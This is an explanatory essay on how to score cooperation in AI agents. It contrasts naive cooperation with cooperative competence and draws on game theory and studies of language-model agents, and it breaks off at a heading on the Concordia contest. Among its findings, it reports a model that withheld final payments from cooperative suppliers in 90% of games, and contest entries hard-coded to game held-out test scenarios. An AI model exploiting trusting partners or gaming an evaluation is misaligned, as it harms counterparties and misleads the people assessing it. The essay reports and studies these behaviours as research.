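# Scoring cooperation in AI agents: naive cooperation versus cooperative competence

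## Cooperative dispositions and cooperative capabilities

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions. When agents work for different people, as in negotiation or trade, their goals only partly overlap, and each may gain at another's expense. Researchers study how agents behave in these settings by having them play social dilemmas, games where each party gains by not cooperating, yet all are worse off if nobody cooperates than if everyone does. The simplest score is the cooperation rate, the share of an agent's decisions in which it chose the cooperative action.

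An agent with a high cooperation rate may be a naive cooperator, which cooperates whatever its partner does. It may instead have cooperative competence, which means it can reach and sustain mutual gain with varied partners without letting them exploit it.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Most of this work builds on a single game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. The table gives the payoffs, with the row player's listed first.

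| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player scores higher by defecting whatever the partner does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. But if both players reason this way, each gets 1, when each could have had 3 by cooperating. Game theorists call the four payoffs temptation (T = 5), reward (R = 3), punishment (P = 1) and the sucker's payoff (S = 0), and the game is a prisoner's dilemma whenever T > R > P > S. For the repeated version they add the condition 2R > T + S, here 6 > 5, so that two players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by both cooperating.

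Played once, the game gives a self-interested player no reason to cooperate. Repetition can supply one, because a defection now may cost the partner's cooperation later. Suppose that another round follows each round with probability δ, and that the partner cooperates until the first defection and then defects for good. An agent that keeps cooperating with this partner expects 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which comes to 3/(1 − δ). An agent that defects from the start gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

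3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), that is, when δ ≥ 1/2.

At δ = 1/2 the players expect, on average, just one more round after the present one, so the future need not be long.

The result depends heavily on the partner, though. Against a player that never reacts, defection is still the best reply in every round, and two players who both expect defection have no reason to stop defecting. Cooperation can also unravel when both players know which round is the last. They will defect in that round, which leaves them no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the start. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, point out that this unravelling also requires each player to know that the other knows the end date, to know that the other knows that, and so on through at least as many levels as the game has rounds. With fewer levels, cooperation can survive.

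### The standard strategies

A strategy is a rule that picks the next move from the history of play. Five of them come up again and again:

- **Always cooperate** is the naive cooperator in its pure form.
- **Always defect** is its opposite.
- **Tit-for-tat** cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies the partner's previous move.
- **Grim trigger** cooperates until the partner's first defection and then defects for ever. It is the partner in the calculation above.
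- **Generous tit-for-tat** plays like tit-for-tat but lets some defections pass, cooperating after a defection with a fixed probability, for instance one third.

Tit-for-tat deters defection slightly less than grim trigger does. A partner can defect, take one round of punishment, and then resume cooperation with tit-for-tat, so sustaining cooperation requires δ ≥ 2/3, compared with 1/2 for grim trigger. Grim trigger loses this advantage once players make mistakes, because a single accidental defection ends cooperation permanently. Tit-for-tat has a milder version of this problem. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns retaliating, and each alternates between 5 and 0, averaging 2.5 per round instead of 3. Forgiving some defections breaks the cycle but makes defection more rewarding. Against a version that forgives one-third of defections, a partner that always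 defects averages about 2.33 per round, well above the 1 it would soon get from plain tit-for-tat but still below the 3 it could get by cooperating.

### Axelrod's tournaments

The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two computer tournaments between strategies like these. *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) describes the first, for which he recruited mainly experts in game theory. Tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won against thirteen other programs. *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) describes the second, whose 62 entrants could study the first tournament's results beforehand. Tit-for-tat won again. Axelrod attributed its success to five properties: it is never the first to defect, it retaliates, it returns to cooperation, it does not try to outscore its partner, and it is simple enough for the partner to work out.

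In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving Fortran programs running again and replayed the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the runs and a more elaborate entry by Otto Borufsen won 31%, so a different set of random numbers in 1980 could have produced a different winner.

The field also suited tit-for-tat. Programs cooperated on 75% of moves on average, and many entrants had designed theirs to get along with rules like it. When Knight and colleagues flipped 1% of moves at random, Borufsen's program overtook tit-for-tat. In a field of 272 strategies, Borufsen's program placed 16th, the highest of the original entries. Most of the programs above it were machine-trained, and they cooperated strongly with one another and exploited weaker players. Tit-for-tat sustains cooperation among willing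 players, but it is not a universal standard for scoring agents.

### What an agent tends to do and what it can do

A record of moves doesn't show why the player made them. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, a call for research proposals, separates capabilities (what a system can do) from propensities (what it tends to do), also called dispositions. The foundation's examples of propensities include valuing a certain idea of fairness, seeking influence over other agents, vengefulness and spite. Some dispositions can help or harm cooperation depending on the setting. A tendency to punish, for example, may sustain cooperation or start a feud.

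The foundation also warns against confusing cooperativeness with pure altruism. An agent that always cooperates in prisoner's dilemmas is altruistic and exploitable, and the foundation doubts that anyone would deploy it in most real settings. The foundation hopes to see dispositions that lead to mutual benefit even when some other agents are exploitative.

The companion call, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, notes that many cooperation-relevant capabilities are dual-use. Skill at predicting a partner helps an agent exploit that partner as much as it helps an agent reach a fair deal. Even real cooperation can harm outsiders, as when bidders in an auction agree to fix the price. A high capability score therefore does not guarantee that an agent has good intentions.

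### Four groups of capabilities

Dafoe and colleagues sort the relevant capabilities into four groups and illustrate them with small games.

*Understanding* means taking proper account of the consequences of one's own actions, what others will do, and the beliefs and preferences behind their behaviour. For example, two researchers may be choosing between two problems to work on. The first is happy with either as long as they collaborate, while the second clearly prefers one. If the first doesn't know this, they may end up working on different problems, which leaves both worse off even though neither bears the other ill will.

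*Communication* helps when several outcomes are stable and the players have to settle on one. In the stag hunt, two hunters do best by hunting the stag together, but a hunter who goes after it alone does badly, while hunting hare is safe. Announcing "stag" is enough, because a speaker who expects the listener to believe it does best by following through. Communication helps less when the players' interests conflict. In the game of chicken, where two drivers head for each other and each wants the other to swerve, a driver may pretend not to have heard the other's announcement.

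*Commitment* means binding oneself to a future action in a way that a partner can rely on. The prisoner's dilemma requires commitment because both players already know everything relevant, so more talk changes nothing. If one player can bind itself to cooperate if and only if the other does, the other cooperates, since it gets 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. An unconditional promise to cooperate gives the partner a reason to defect, since it then gets 5 for defecting and only 3 for cooperating. A naive cooperator acts as if it had made this unconditional promise to everyone it meets.

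*Institutions* are the conventions, norms and formal rules around a game. They belong to a group, so a test of a single agent can at most show whether the agent recognises them, follows them or helps to set them up. Dafoe and colleagues say that institutions can link one game to further games. On that view, a tester who has the same two agents meet for 200 rounds has already linked the games for them, which is part of the work of cooperating.

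Reciprocity, which means cooperating more after a partner has cooperated than after it has defected, falls mostly under understanding. Dafoe and colleagues read tit-for-tat as a set of implicit predictions about the other player: opening with cooperation may bring cooperation in return, answering defection with defection deters more of it, and returning to cooperation lets both sides recover from a mistake. They also describe tit-for-tat as a norm that can sustain itself in repeated games, so reciprocity falls partly under institutions too.

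Resistance to exploitation draws on several groups of capabilities rather than forming its own. An agent needs understanding to recognize what an exploiter is trying to do, and communication skills to discount misleading messages. It may also need commitment to make a threat of retaliation credible. These capabilities are useless unless the agent is also disposed to stop cooperating when it should.

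### Reciprocity needs both

To return a partner's cooperation or defection, an agent has to notice and remember what the partner did, and be inclined to change its own behaviour in response. Noticing and remembering took almost no work in Axelrod's second tournament, because the software gave every program its partner's last move, along with the turn number and both running scores. Tit-for-tat just repeated that move as its own. Borufsen's program did a little more, checking every 25 turns how often the partner had cooperated and switching to defection if the partner looked random or hostile. A language model in a long negotiation isn't given its partner's moves, so it has to work out from the conversation who did what, and whether a vague reply or a late delivery counts as defection.

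A bug in one of the old programs shows how easily a failure of skill can be mistaken for a disposition. Danny Champion's entry cooperates for ten rounds and plays tit-for-tat for the next fifteen. After that, it defects only if the partner has just defected, the partner has cooperated in fewer than 60% of rounds so far, and a random draw exceeds that cooperation rate. Knight and colleagues found that the surviving code never resets its count of the partner's cooperative moves between matches. A count left over from an earlier opponent makes a new one look more cooperative than it is, so the program retaliates less often than its author intended. The retaliation rule itself is intact, but an observer who saw only the moves would probably attribute the leniency to a forgiving disposition.

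### Four agents

Crossing the two distinctions gives four agents. Suppose each plays ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with three partners in turn.

The first agent is willing and able to cooperate. It aims for mutual gain, keeps track of its partner's moves, and plays tit-for-tat. The second is willing but unable. It also tries to play tit-for-tat, but it fails to detect defections, so it keeps cooperating. The third is able but unwilling. It reads its partners well and could sustain cooperation with any that respond to its moves, but it is spiteful and aims only to finish ahead, so it always defects. The fourth is neither willing nor able, and it defects out of habit without tracking anything. The table shows total payoffs, with the agent's listed first.

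| Agent | Partner always cooperates | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing and able | 30, 30 | 30, 30 | 9, 14 |
| Willing but unable | 30, 30 | 30, 30 | 0, 50 |
| Able but unwilling | 50, 0 | 14, 9 | 10, 10 |
| Neither | 50, 0 | 14, 9 | 10, 10 |

The top two agents are indistinguishable when paired with the two friendlier partners. They differ only against the defector, which takes 50 points from the exploitable agent and 14 from the other. A ranking by cooperation rate would put the exploitable agent first, at 100% compared with 70%.

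The bottom two rows match in every cell, and adding more partners would not separate them, since both agents defect against everyone. A tester would have to change the agents' incentives, for example by rewarding each for the joint total. The able agent could then start cooperating with a tit-for-tat partner, while the other would keep defecting. Inability can also make an agent look hostile rather than kind. An agent that mistook cooperation for defection would retaliate against partners that had cooperated.

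### An early measurement in language models

*Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* (Chan, Riché and Clifton, 2023) was an early attempt to measure how cooperative language models are, using everyday stories instead of payoff tables. The stories were based on four games: the prisoner's dilemma and games about splitting a resource, accepting or refusing an unfair split, and punishing somebody who has broken an agreement. Paid workers and a GPT-3 model wrote the stories.

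Writing a valid prisoner's dilemma was hard. The researchers threw out 34 of the 80 that people had written, often because the story described some other game. When they rechecked a sample of the model's stories, they found that the paid reviewers had misjudged 85% of the prisoner's dilemmas. The final set held 786 scenarios. Misclassified stories matter for any cooperation score because an agent that cooperates in what is really a stag hunt may only be following its own interest.

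Larger GPT-3 models trained to follow instructions chose the cooperative option more often, while the other models' choices hardly changed with size. None of the models behaved noticeably differently depending on whether the parties would meet only once or indefinitely, although this should determine whether a self-interested player cooperates. In 29 of 36 longer dialogues, one model's first advice was to cooperate, and it tended to keep that advice even after being told that the other party was an enemy or untrustworthy. Chan and colleagues note that too strong a tendency to cooperate may open an agent to exploitation.

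These models are long out of date, but their results are hard to place on the two axes, and newer tests can have the same problem. Ignoring the time horizon looks like a gap in understanding. Yet the largest model cooperated much less in the prisoner's dilemma when the researchers told it to act as a game theorist, so it may have been able to follow the incentives all along but not done so by default. Or it may have learned from its training text that game theorists defect. The scenarios cannot show which explanation is right. They also had no live partner, so no model could reciprocate or be exploited by a partner who did not.

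## Why a high cooperation rate can pick the wrong agent

With a live partner instead of a written scenario, the model can reciprocate and the partner can exploit it. But if the tester records only how often the model cooperated, a model that detects cheating and stops cooperating will score lower than one that never detects it.

### The formula and its uses

If an agent makes n decisions in a test, its cooperation rate is

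p = (1/n) · Σ I(aᵢ = cooperate),

where aᵢ is the i-th decision and I equals 1 if the agent cooperated and 0 if it defected. An agent that cooperates in 21 of 30 rounds has a rate of 70%.

Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, use this formula and call the rate their "most important and interesting metric". They ran prisoner's dilemma tournaments with three small models under three sets of rules. Cogito cooperated in 50% to 59% of rounds, Qwen3 in 22% to 32%, and Phi-4 in 13% to 43%. A player that tossed a coin every round would have had a rate of 50%, higher than Qwen3 or Phi-4 reached. After each match, they also asked the models about the rules, the state of the game and the opponent's behaviour. Cogito did worst on these questions, and Tonini and Galke suspect that its cooperation came from built-in bias or shallow pattern matching.

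The cooperation rate was still a headline measure in October 2026. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) used it to compare five small open models with human players over 100 rounds. The humans cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% when partners kept changing, while Qwen 2.5 cooperated in every round of both versions. Gao and Raffo warn that an aggregate rate can hide important differences in how players behave.

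Studies in this field conventionally characterise a model by its cooperation rate on a single payoff table, according to *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026). Han, Huynh and colleagues multiplied every payoff in a prisoner's dilemma by the same constant, using values from 0.01 to 1,000. This changes the units but not which move has the higher payoff, yet Grok 4.20's cooperation rate ranged from 27% to 91%. The other four models stayed between those two rates at every scale, so the choice of units alone could rank Grok last or first.

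An agent's cooperation rate also depends on what counts as cooperation. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) used a public goods game, in which each member of a group decides how much to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool and divides it equally among all members, whether they contributed or not. Each agent had 20 tokens per round, and the researchers counted any contribution above zero as cooperation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 therefore had a higher cooperation rate than Gemini 2.5 Flash (100% versus 96%), even though it gave fewer tokens on average (10 versus 12).

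### Why every refusal lowers the score

All of these are problems of measurement, and a careful tester could fix them. The deeper trouble is in the formula. Suppose that partner j accounts for a share wⱼ of an agent's decisions, and that the agent cooperates with this partner at a rate pⱼ. The overall rate is then

p = Σ wⱼpⱼ.

This sum does not depend on what partner j did. Refusing to cooperate with a proven cheat lowers the rate by 1/n per round, exactly as much as betraying a willing partner does. An agent reaches 100% only by cooperating with every partner in every round, so an unconditional cooperator gets the maximum rate in any partner pool (the set of other agents it plays and the share of each). An agent that defects to defend itself can match that rate only if no partner ever gives it a reason to defect.

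A more varied pool of partners doesn't help and can make things worse. Against an always-defector, tit-for-tat cooperates in the first of ten rounds and never again. If always-defectors make up a share d of the pool and nobody else defects first, tit-for-tat's cooperation rate is 1 − 0.9d. The rate falls from 100% to 70% when a third of the partners are defectors, and to 55% when half are. A tester who adds defectors to see which agents can protect themselves, but still ranks agents by their overall rate, penalises the ones that do.

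The average can also hide a complete failure to distinguish fair partners from exploiters. If two agents each meet equal numbers of both, one that cooperates half the time with everyone has the same rate as one that always cooperates with fair partners and never with exploiters. Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, tested for this by having models play against programs designed to be either generous or extortionate. They subtracted each model's cooperation rate with the extortionate programs from its rate with the generous ones. The average difference was 0.29 for models trained to reason at length before answering. It was −0.03 for ordinary instruction-following models, which cooperated about equally with both kinds of program, a pattern Jung and colleagues call "passive compliance".

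Some test designers already treat too much cooperation as a failure. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) includes workplace choices in which an agent can go wrong by refusing to coordinate or by giving too much away to a partner. A cooperation rate penalizes an agent for refusing but not for giving too much away.

### A worked example

The ten-round matches from the earlier comparison of four agents show the effect on the ranking. Always cooperate, tit-for-tat and always defect each play one partner of each kind. The table also gives their average points and cooperation rates.

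| Agent | Against always cooperate | Against tit-for-tat | Against always defect | Average points | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 30 | 0 | 20 | 100% |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 30 | 9 | 23 | 70% |
| Always defect | 50 | 14 | 10 | 24.7 | 0% |

The naive agent ranks first by cooperation rate but last by points, where the exploiter ranks first. Tit-for-tat is second in both rankings, although it is the only agent that works well with willing partners and also limits its losses against the defector.

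Always defect leads only because the pool includes an always-cooperator. Without that partner, the average scores are 19.5 points for tit-for-tat, 15 for always cooperate and 12 for always defect, so tit-for-tat wins and always defect comes last. The ranking by cooperation rate stays the same.

For other pools, let a, t and d be the shares of always-cooperators, tit-for-tat players and always-defectors. The average points are:

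- **Always cooperate:** 30a + 30t
- **Tit-for-tat:** 30a + 30t + 9d
- **Always defect:** 50a + 14t + 10d

Tit-for-tat outscores always cooperate by 9d, so it is ahead whenever the pool contains any defectors. It outscores always defect only when 16t > 20a + d. If a third of the pool are defectors, naive cooperators must make up less than about 29% of it for this to hold. In the table they made up 33%, slightly above that limit, so always defect scored highest.

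No single pool of partners can permanently establish which agent is best. Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, states as a proposition that, if the future matters enough, no strategy is best regardless of what the other player does. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of social dilemmas, likewise measures an agent's performance only relative to a population of other agents. The mix in a population can also change as successful strategies spread.

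Recent models can earn a top score the way the exploiter does. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), language models acted as customers who made contracts with suppliers. Against cooperative suppliers, GPT-5.6-Sol earned the most and defected unilaterally in 90% of games. It typically withheld the final payment after all the goods had arrived, when the supplier had nothing left to withhold. The models also protected themselves fairly well against a supplier that defected immediately. A ranking by earnings would reward both this self-protection, which a tester wants, and the failure to pay cooperative suppliers.

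### Tests against copies

Many experimenters avoid choosing partners for a model by having it play copies of itself, which is called self-play. In self-play, neither a naive cooperator nor a reciprocator meets a partner that defects, which is the only situation in which the two behave differently.

Two always-cooperators cooperate in every round. So do two tit-for-tat players, because each starts by cooperating and then copies the other's previous move. Over ten rounds, each player in either pair earns 30 points and has a cooperation rate of 100%. A longer game would not distinguish the two pairs. Grim trigger, generous tit-for-tat and any other strategy that is never the first to defect also produce the same record when paired with themselves.

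Qwen 2.5 cooperated in all 100 rounds in Gao and Raffo's experiment and earned 300 points. Mutual cooperation paid each player 3 points per round, so its partner must have cooperated in every round too. Qwen may have been a naive cooperator, but tit-for-tat would have produced the same moves and the same score, so its perfect cooperation rate doesn't show which strategy it used.

Random errors separate the two strategies in self-play, but the naive one scores higher. If 1% of moves flip by accident, two always-cooperators still cooperate 99% of the time and average about 2.99 points a round. Two tit-for-tat players keep falling into cycles of retaliation, and sometimes into mutual defection, so over a long game they cooperate only half the time and average 2.25 points. A tester who ranked the two strategies by cooperation rate or points in noisy self-play would pick always-cooperate, which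 any defector could exploit.

Han and colleagues also tested each model only against itself, and tried to infer the strategy behind each record of ten moves by comparing it with four rules: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, and win-stay-lose-shift, which repeats a move that scored well and changes one that scored badly. Most records fitted none of the rules, and the rest often fitted several. About 95% of the tit-for-tat labels went to records that matched no rule exactly, for which a trained classifier selected tit-for-tat as the closest. Han and colleagues therefore describe the labels as resemblances and don't claim to have identified any model's strategy.

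Self-play can also make an agent look worse than it is. In Seyedin and colleagues' experiment, groups of five Qwen Plus agents contributed nothing when they had no way to communicate and no manager. With messages and a manager who could reward and punish them, they cooperated in 56% to 76% of cases. Qwen then joined mixed groups with four other models, again with messages and an elected manager, and cooperated every time, so its partners made a large difference even when it could communicate and had a manager. A tester who had only the first result would have rejected an agent that works well with cooperative partners.

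*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) defines cooperative intelligence to include an agent's ability to achieve goals with a wide range of co-players. A self-play score tests the agent with only one co-player, a copy of itself, which it may never meet in use.

### Costs to third parties

An exploitable agent is a problem for others as well as its owner, because it rewards defection. Over ten rounds, an always-defector scores 50 points against the naive agent but only 14 against tit-for-tat. Two players who cooperate throughout score 30 each, so compared with cooperating, always defecting gains a player 20 points against a naive cooperator and loses 16 against tit-for-tat.

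A player that can't tell its partners apart has to treat them all alike. If a share x of them are naive and the rest play tit-for-tat, defecting earns it 50x + 14(1 − x), or 14 + 36x, per ten-round match. Cooperating earns it 30, so defecting is better once x passes 4/9, or about 44%. The tit-for-tat players then get 9 points from each match with this player instead of 30, although they did nothing to encourage its defection. Axelrod objects to unconditional cooperation because it can hurt innocent bystanders whom the exploiter meets later, and because it leaves the rest of the community to reform a player that somebody else has spoiled.

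In the two-player game, retaliating against a constant defector at least improves the agent's own score, since tit-for-tat gets 1 point a round where the naive agent gets 0. Enforcing cooperation in a group usually requires giving up more. In one public goods game, five members have 20 tokens each, and the experimenter multiplies whatever they contribute by 1.6 and divides it equally among them. If everyone contributes everything, each ends up with 32 tokens. If one member contributes nothing, the four contributors get 25.6 each and the free rider gets 45.6.

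Suppose members can also punish each other, and each token spent on punishment takes three from its target. Five tokens then reduce the free rider's total to 30.6, less than it would have had by contributing. But if one contributor spends all five, that contributor drops to 20.6 while the other three keep their 25.6. Everyone in the group benefits if the free rider contributes next time, no matter who punished it, so each contributor would rather leave the punishing to someone else.

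An agent that contributes to the common good but doesn't help protect it is a second-order free rider. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* describes how cooperators who never punish free riders can do better than those who do and gradually displace them, until too few punishers remain to keep ordinary free riders out. *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders* makes the same point by treating punishment itself as a public good.

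The cooperation rate gives the wrong incentive in both kinds of game. In the public goods example, all four contributors score 100%, including the three who left the punishment to the fourth. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only way to punish is to defect, so a player who punishes lowers its own cooperation rate.

How much harm this does depends on the other agents in the group. Seyedin and colleagues put one Qwen agent with four Claude agents, let them send messages but gave them no manager, and saw 99.5% cooperation over 20 rounds without any agent having to punish another. When an unmanaged group of five contained both Qwen and Grok, the two models that had mostly free-ridden on their own, both drifted towards contributing nothing by the last round. A group can apparently keep cooperating without enforcement when it has one potential defector, at least if its members can talk.

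### Who supports enforcement?

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, measured contribution and support for enforcement separately. Seven agents running the same model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. At the start of each round, every agent chose between a group with sanctions and one without, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. Afterwards, members of the group with sanctions could spend a token to give another member one extra token or to take three away. The prompts included no suggested goal or instruction to cooperate.

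The table shows six of the nine model versions and results from an earlier experiment with people. For the human players, the share choosing sanctions comes from the final rounds.

| Player | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 18.3 | 92.9% | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0.50 |
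| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini (medium) | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 |

The title refers to the finding that OpenAI's reasoning models, here o1-mini and o3-mini, contributed less than the conventional ones. The second column of figures, which shows how often each model chose the group with sanctions, is at least as relevant to scoring cooperation. Llama gave the most and almost always joined the group where others could punish it, and DeepSeek and GPT-4o nearly always joined it too. Describing these models only as generous leaves out that they chose to be subject to sanctions. Models that contribute more also don't always choose sanctions more often. GPT-4o-mini gave slightly more than DeepSeek or GPT-4o but avoided sanctions in about four rounds out of ten, while the medium version of o3-mini gave barely half its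 tokens and chose sanctions every time.

But an agent can join such a group without enforcing its rules. Llama gave about one punishment for every 17 rewards, whereas the human players punished more often than they rewarded. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues doubt whether the models understand deterrence. The experiment can't really settle this, because each model played only with copies of itself. None of the four conventional models ever contributed 5 tokens or fewer, the researchers' threshold for free riding, so these agents had no free riders to punish. If they had met one, they might have punished it, or they might have kept giving rewards and left the punishing to others.

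### Teams with a shared goal

The best reply to this argument is that many agents will never meet an exploiter. A company may run a team of agents on a single task, with one budget and one result that matters. No agent gains by cheating another, so vigilance has little value, and the company may be right to choose agents simply for their readiness to cooperate.

Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) provide evidence for this view in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*. They had 41 open-weight models play six group games and used each model's average behaviour as its cooperative profile. The same models then worked in teams on four scientific tasks, such as finding interactions between species in an ecological dataset. In each of more than 17,000 simulations, four teams of two or three agents, all running the same model, worked in sequence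 and drew on a shared budget. Another language model graded the final reports from 0 to 1 on accuracy, quality and completeness.

The game profiles predicted the grades even after the researchers controlled for model size and three standard tests of ability. This is useful in practice because one pass through all six games took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for a single science run.

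However, the results were not in the same direction in every game. The table shows the estimated change in each grade for a model one standard deviation higher on the given behaviour.

| Behaviour in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort, where the lowest effort limits everyone's payoff | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| Contribution to one's own group in a public goods game | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |
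| Withdrawals from a supply that all groups need | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
| Extraction from a common resource | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043 |
| The same, when members can punish each other | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |

Giving in the public goods game is the measure closest to an ordinary cooperation rate, and models that gave more produced less accurate and less complete reports. Models that put in more effort were more accurate but finished less of the work. Withdrawals from the shared supply were the only measure whose three estimates had the same sign, and all were negative.

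Even in that game, the most restrained model would not be the best one. Each member uses what it withdraws to improve its own part of the work, and the qualities of the parts multiply, so a single poor part can ruin the whole. Under Kumar and colleagues' payoff rule, both groups fail if every member withdraws five units and succeed if every member withdraws six. A member that took nothing would make its own team fail. A score that simply rewarded restraint would not measure the skill of taking enough and no more.

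Some of these estimates also call for caution. Kumar and colleagues report a predictive association and don't claim that cooperative dispositions cause better reports. Each model has only one score per game, so the thousands of simulations provide just 41 cases for estimating how game scores relate to the results, and the analysis fits six game scores and five measures of size and ability to those cases. The two common-resource games are nearly identical, yet their estimates for quality are large and have opposite signs. The researchers interpret this as evidence that responsiveness to punishment matters, but the two scores may also overlap too much for the regression to separate their effects cleanly.

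Kumar and colleagues also found no clear sign that reasoning models cooperated less in the games, though their estimate was uncertain enough to allow for a moderate difference either way. *Corrupted by Reasoning* did find less cooperation, but its runs date from early 2025 and cover only OpenAI's early reasoning models.

So the reply is partly right. A model's behavior in cooperation games can help an owner choose members for a team, but the owner has to pick games that resemble the team's work, because combining all six games into one rate would mix opposing effects. The reply also holds only while the team deals with no outsiders. Every group in these games consisted of copies of one model, so a naive cooperator and a reciprocator could have earned identical profiles. The difference would first show when the team had to deal with an outside supplier or another company's agent.

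## Choosing the partners and weighting the results

To see how an agent treats outsiders, a tester has to choose outside partners for it, and that choice can decide the ranking. In the worked example with three partners, removing the always-cooperator from the partners moved always defect from first place to last among the same tested agents.

### Where the partners come from

The simplest partner is a script, a fixed program such as tit-for-tat. Because the tester knows the script's exact rule, they know what a good reply looks like, and they can repeat the same test on later models. But most scripts don't talk, bargain or change their plans, and the famous ones appear often in the text that language models learn from. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, found that Google's Gemini models in particular often worked out which classic strategy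 they were facing and adjusted to it. A model that recognises tit-for-tat may be remembering how to respond to it, and could do worse against an unfamiliar strategy.

In cross-play, the tested agents are paired with each other. This is closer to what an agent encounters in use, including partners that are vague or change their minds. But every score then depends on which other agents are tested. When a match goes badly, the result alone doesn't show which agent was at fault, and adding a new model changes the scores of all the old ones. The number of pairings grows quickly, from 15 for six agents to 276 for 24. And if most current models are inclined to cooperate, cross-play may include very few agents that would exploit a naive partner.

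Held-out partners are scripts or models that the tester keeps hidden until the developers have finished their agents. Hiding them stops developers from tuning an agent to the test, but it also stops outsiders from checking what kind of behaviour the test rewards. The protection also weakens over time, since developers learn something about the hidden partners from every score they get.

Most testers will want scripted partners for diagnosis and some hidden partners to check whether the agent has been tuned to the test. Cross-play is worth the effort when the agent will deal with other companies' models. Any of these pools may lack a partner that can find the agent's weak spot, so some testers build exploiters to look for it.

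### Residents and visitors

The tester also has to decide how many of each agent to put in a group. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes a widely used way of doing this. Melting Pot is a collection of more than 50 small simulated worlds, with over 250 test scenarios for agents trained in them. Each scenario combines a "substrate", meaning the map and its rules, with a "background population" of other agents. Developers may train their agents in the substrate for as long as they like, but those agents never meet the background population before the test. The main score is the average reward of the tested agents, excluding the background population.

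In a *resident* test, the tested agents are the majority, and the test checks whether the cooperation they have built up survives when a few strangers join. In a *visitor* test, they are the minority, often a single agent, and must work out how the others behave and fit in or protect themselves. In the Territory worlds, for example, players claim resources by painting them and can knock each other out with a beam. One resident test adds one aggressive bot to a group of eight tested agents. The matching visitor test puts one tested agent among eight such bots, which can attack from any direction.

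The prisoner's dilemma shows how much the two tests differ. Suppose each player in a group of five plays one ten-round match with every other player. The table gives average points per match.

| Tested agent | Resident: four copies and one defector | That defector's own points | Visitor among defectors | Visitor among tit-for-tat players | Visitor among always-cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
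| Always cooperate | 22.5 | 50 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Tit-for-tat | 24.8 | 14 | 9 | 30 | 30 |
| Always defect | 10 | 10 | 10 | 14 | 50 |

In the resident test, the naive agent finishes only about two points behind tit-for-tat because three of its four matches are against copies of itself. The defector's score separates the two more clearly, since it earns 50 points against the naive agent and 14 against tit-for-tat. Agapiou and colleagues suggest the background players' return as a secondary measure, mainly to catch agents that harm the players around them. It can also catch agents that are too lenient with defectors. A visitor test among tit-for-tat players can't distinguish the naive agent from tit-for-tat, but it does identify the agent that always defects.

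The last column shows the weakness of scoring an agent by its own reward. Melting Pot has a matching scenario, based on the game of chicken, in which one tested agent joins seven bots that always play "dove", the yielding move. Playing dove in return earns 3 and playing "hawk" earns 5, so an agent gets the top score by taking advantage of all seven. In another scenario, the seven bots yield until somebody plays hawk against them once, then play hawk for the rest of the episode, so the agent has to play dove to do well. An agent that scores highly in both can tell partners that always yield from partners that retaliate, which is a skill. But a tester who wants an agent that doesn't exploit partners that always yield should count a high score in the first scenario against it.

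Sometimes the best response to a stranger is aggressive. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), which covers the original version of the suite, includes a resident test with a bot that busily grabs territory but seldom fires. The tested agents often do best by knocking it out early so they can divide the land fairly among themselves.

Teams were able to game a contest built on Melting Pot even though the partners were hidden. Twenty-three teams entered, and the organisers ran the final entries on 51 held-out scenarios. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) later estimated each entry's abilities from the kinds of scenario in which it did well or badly. The top entries were more likely to score highly in scenarios that required no prosocial ability, and some lower-ranked entries were better at cooperating. The winning team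 had hard-coded its agent for particular worlds. Because developers know the worlds in advance, a team can gain far more from studying them than from learning to deal with unfamiliar partners.

### The Concordia contest

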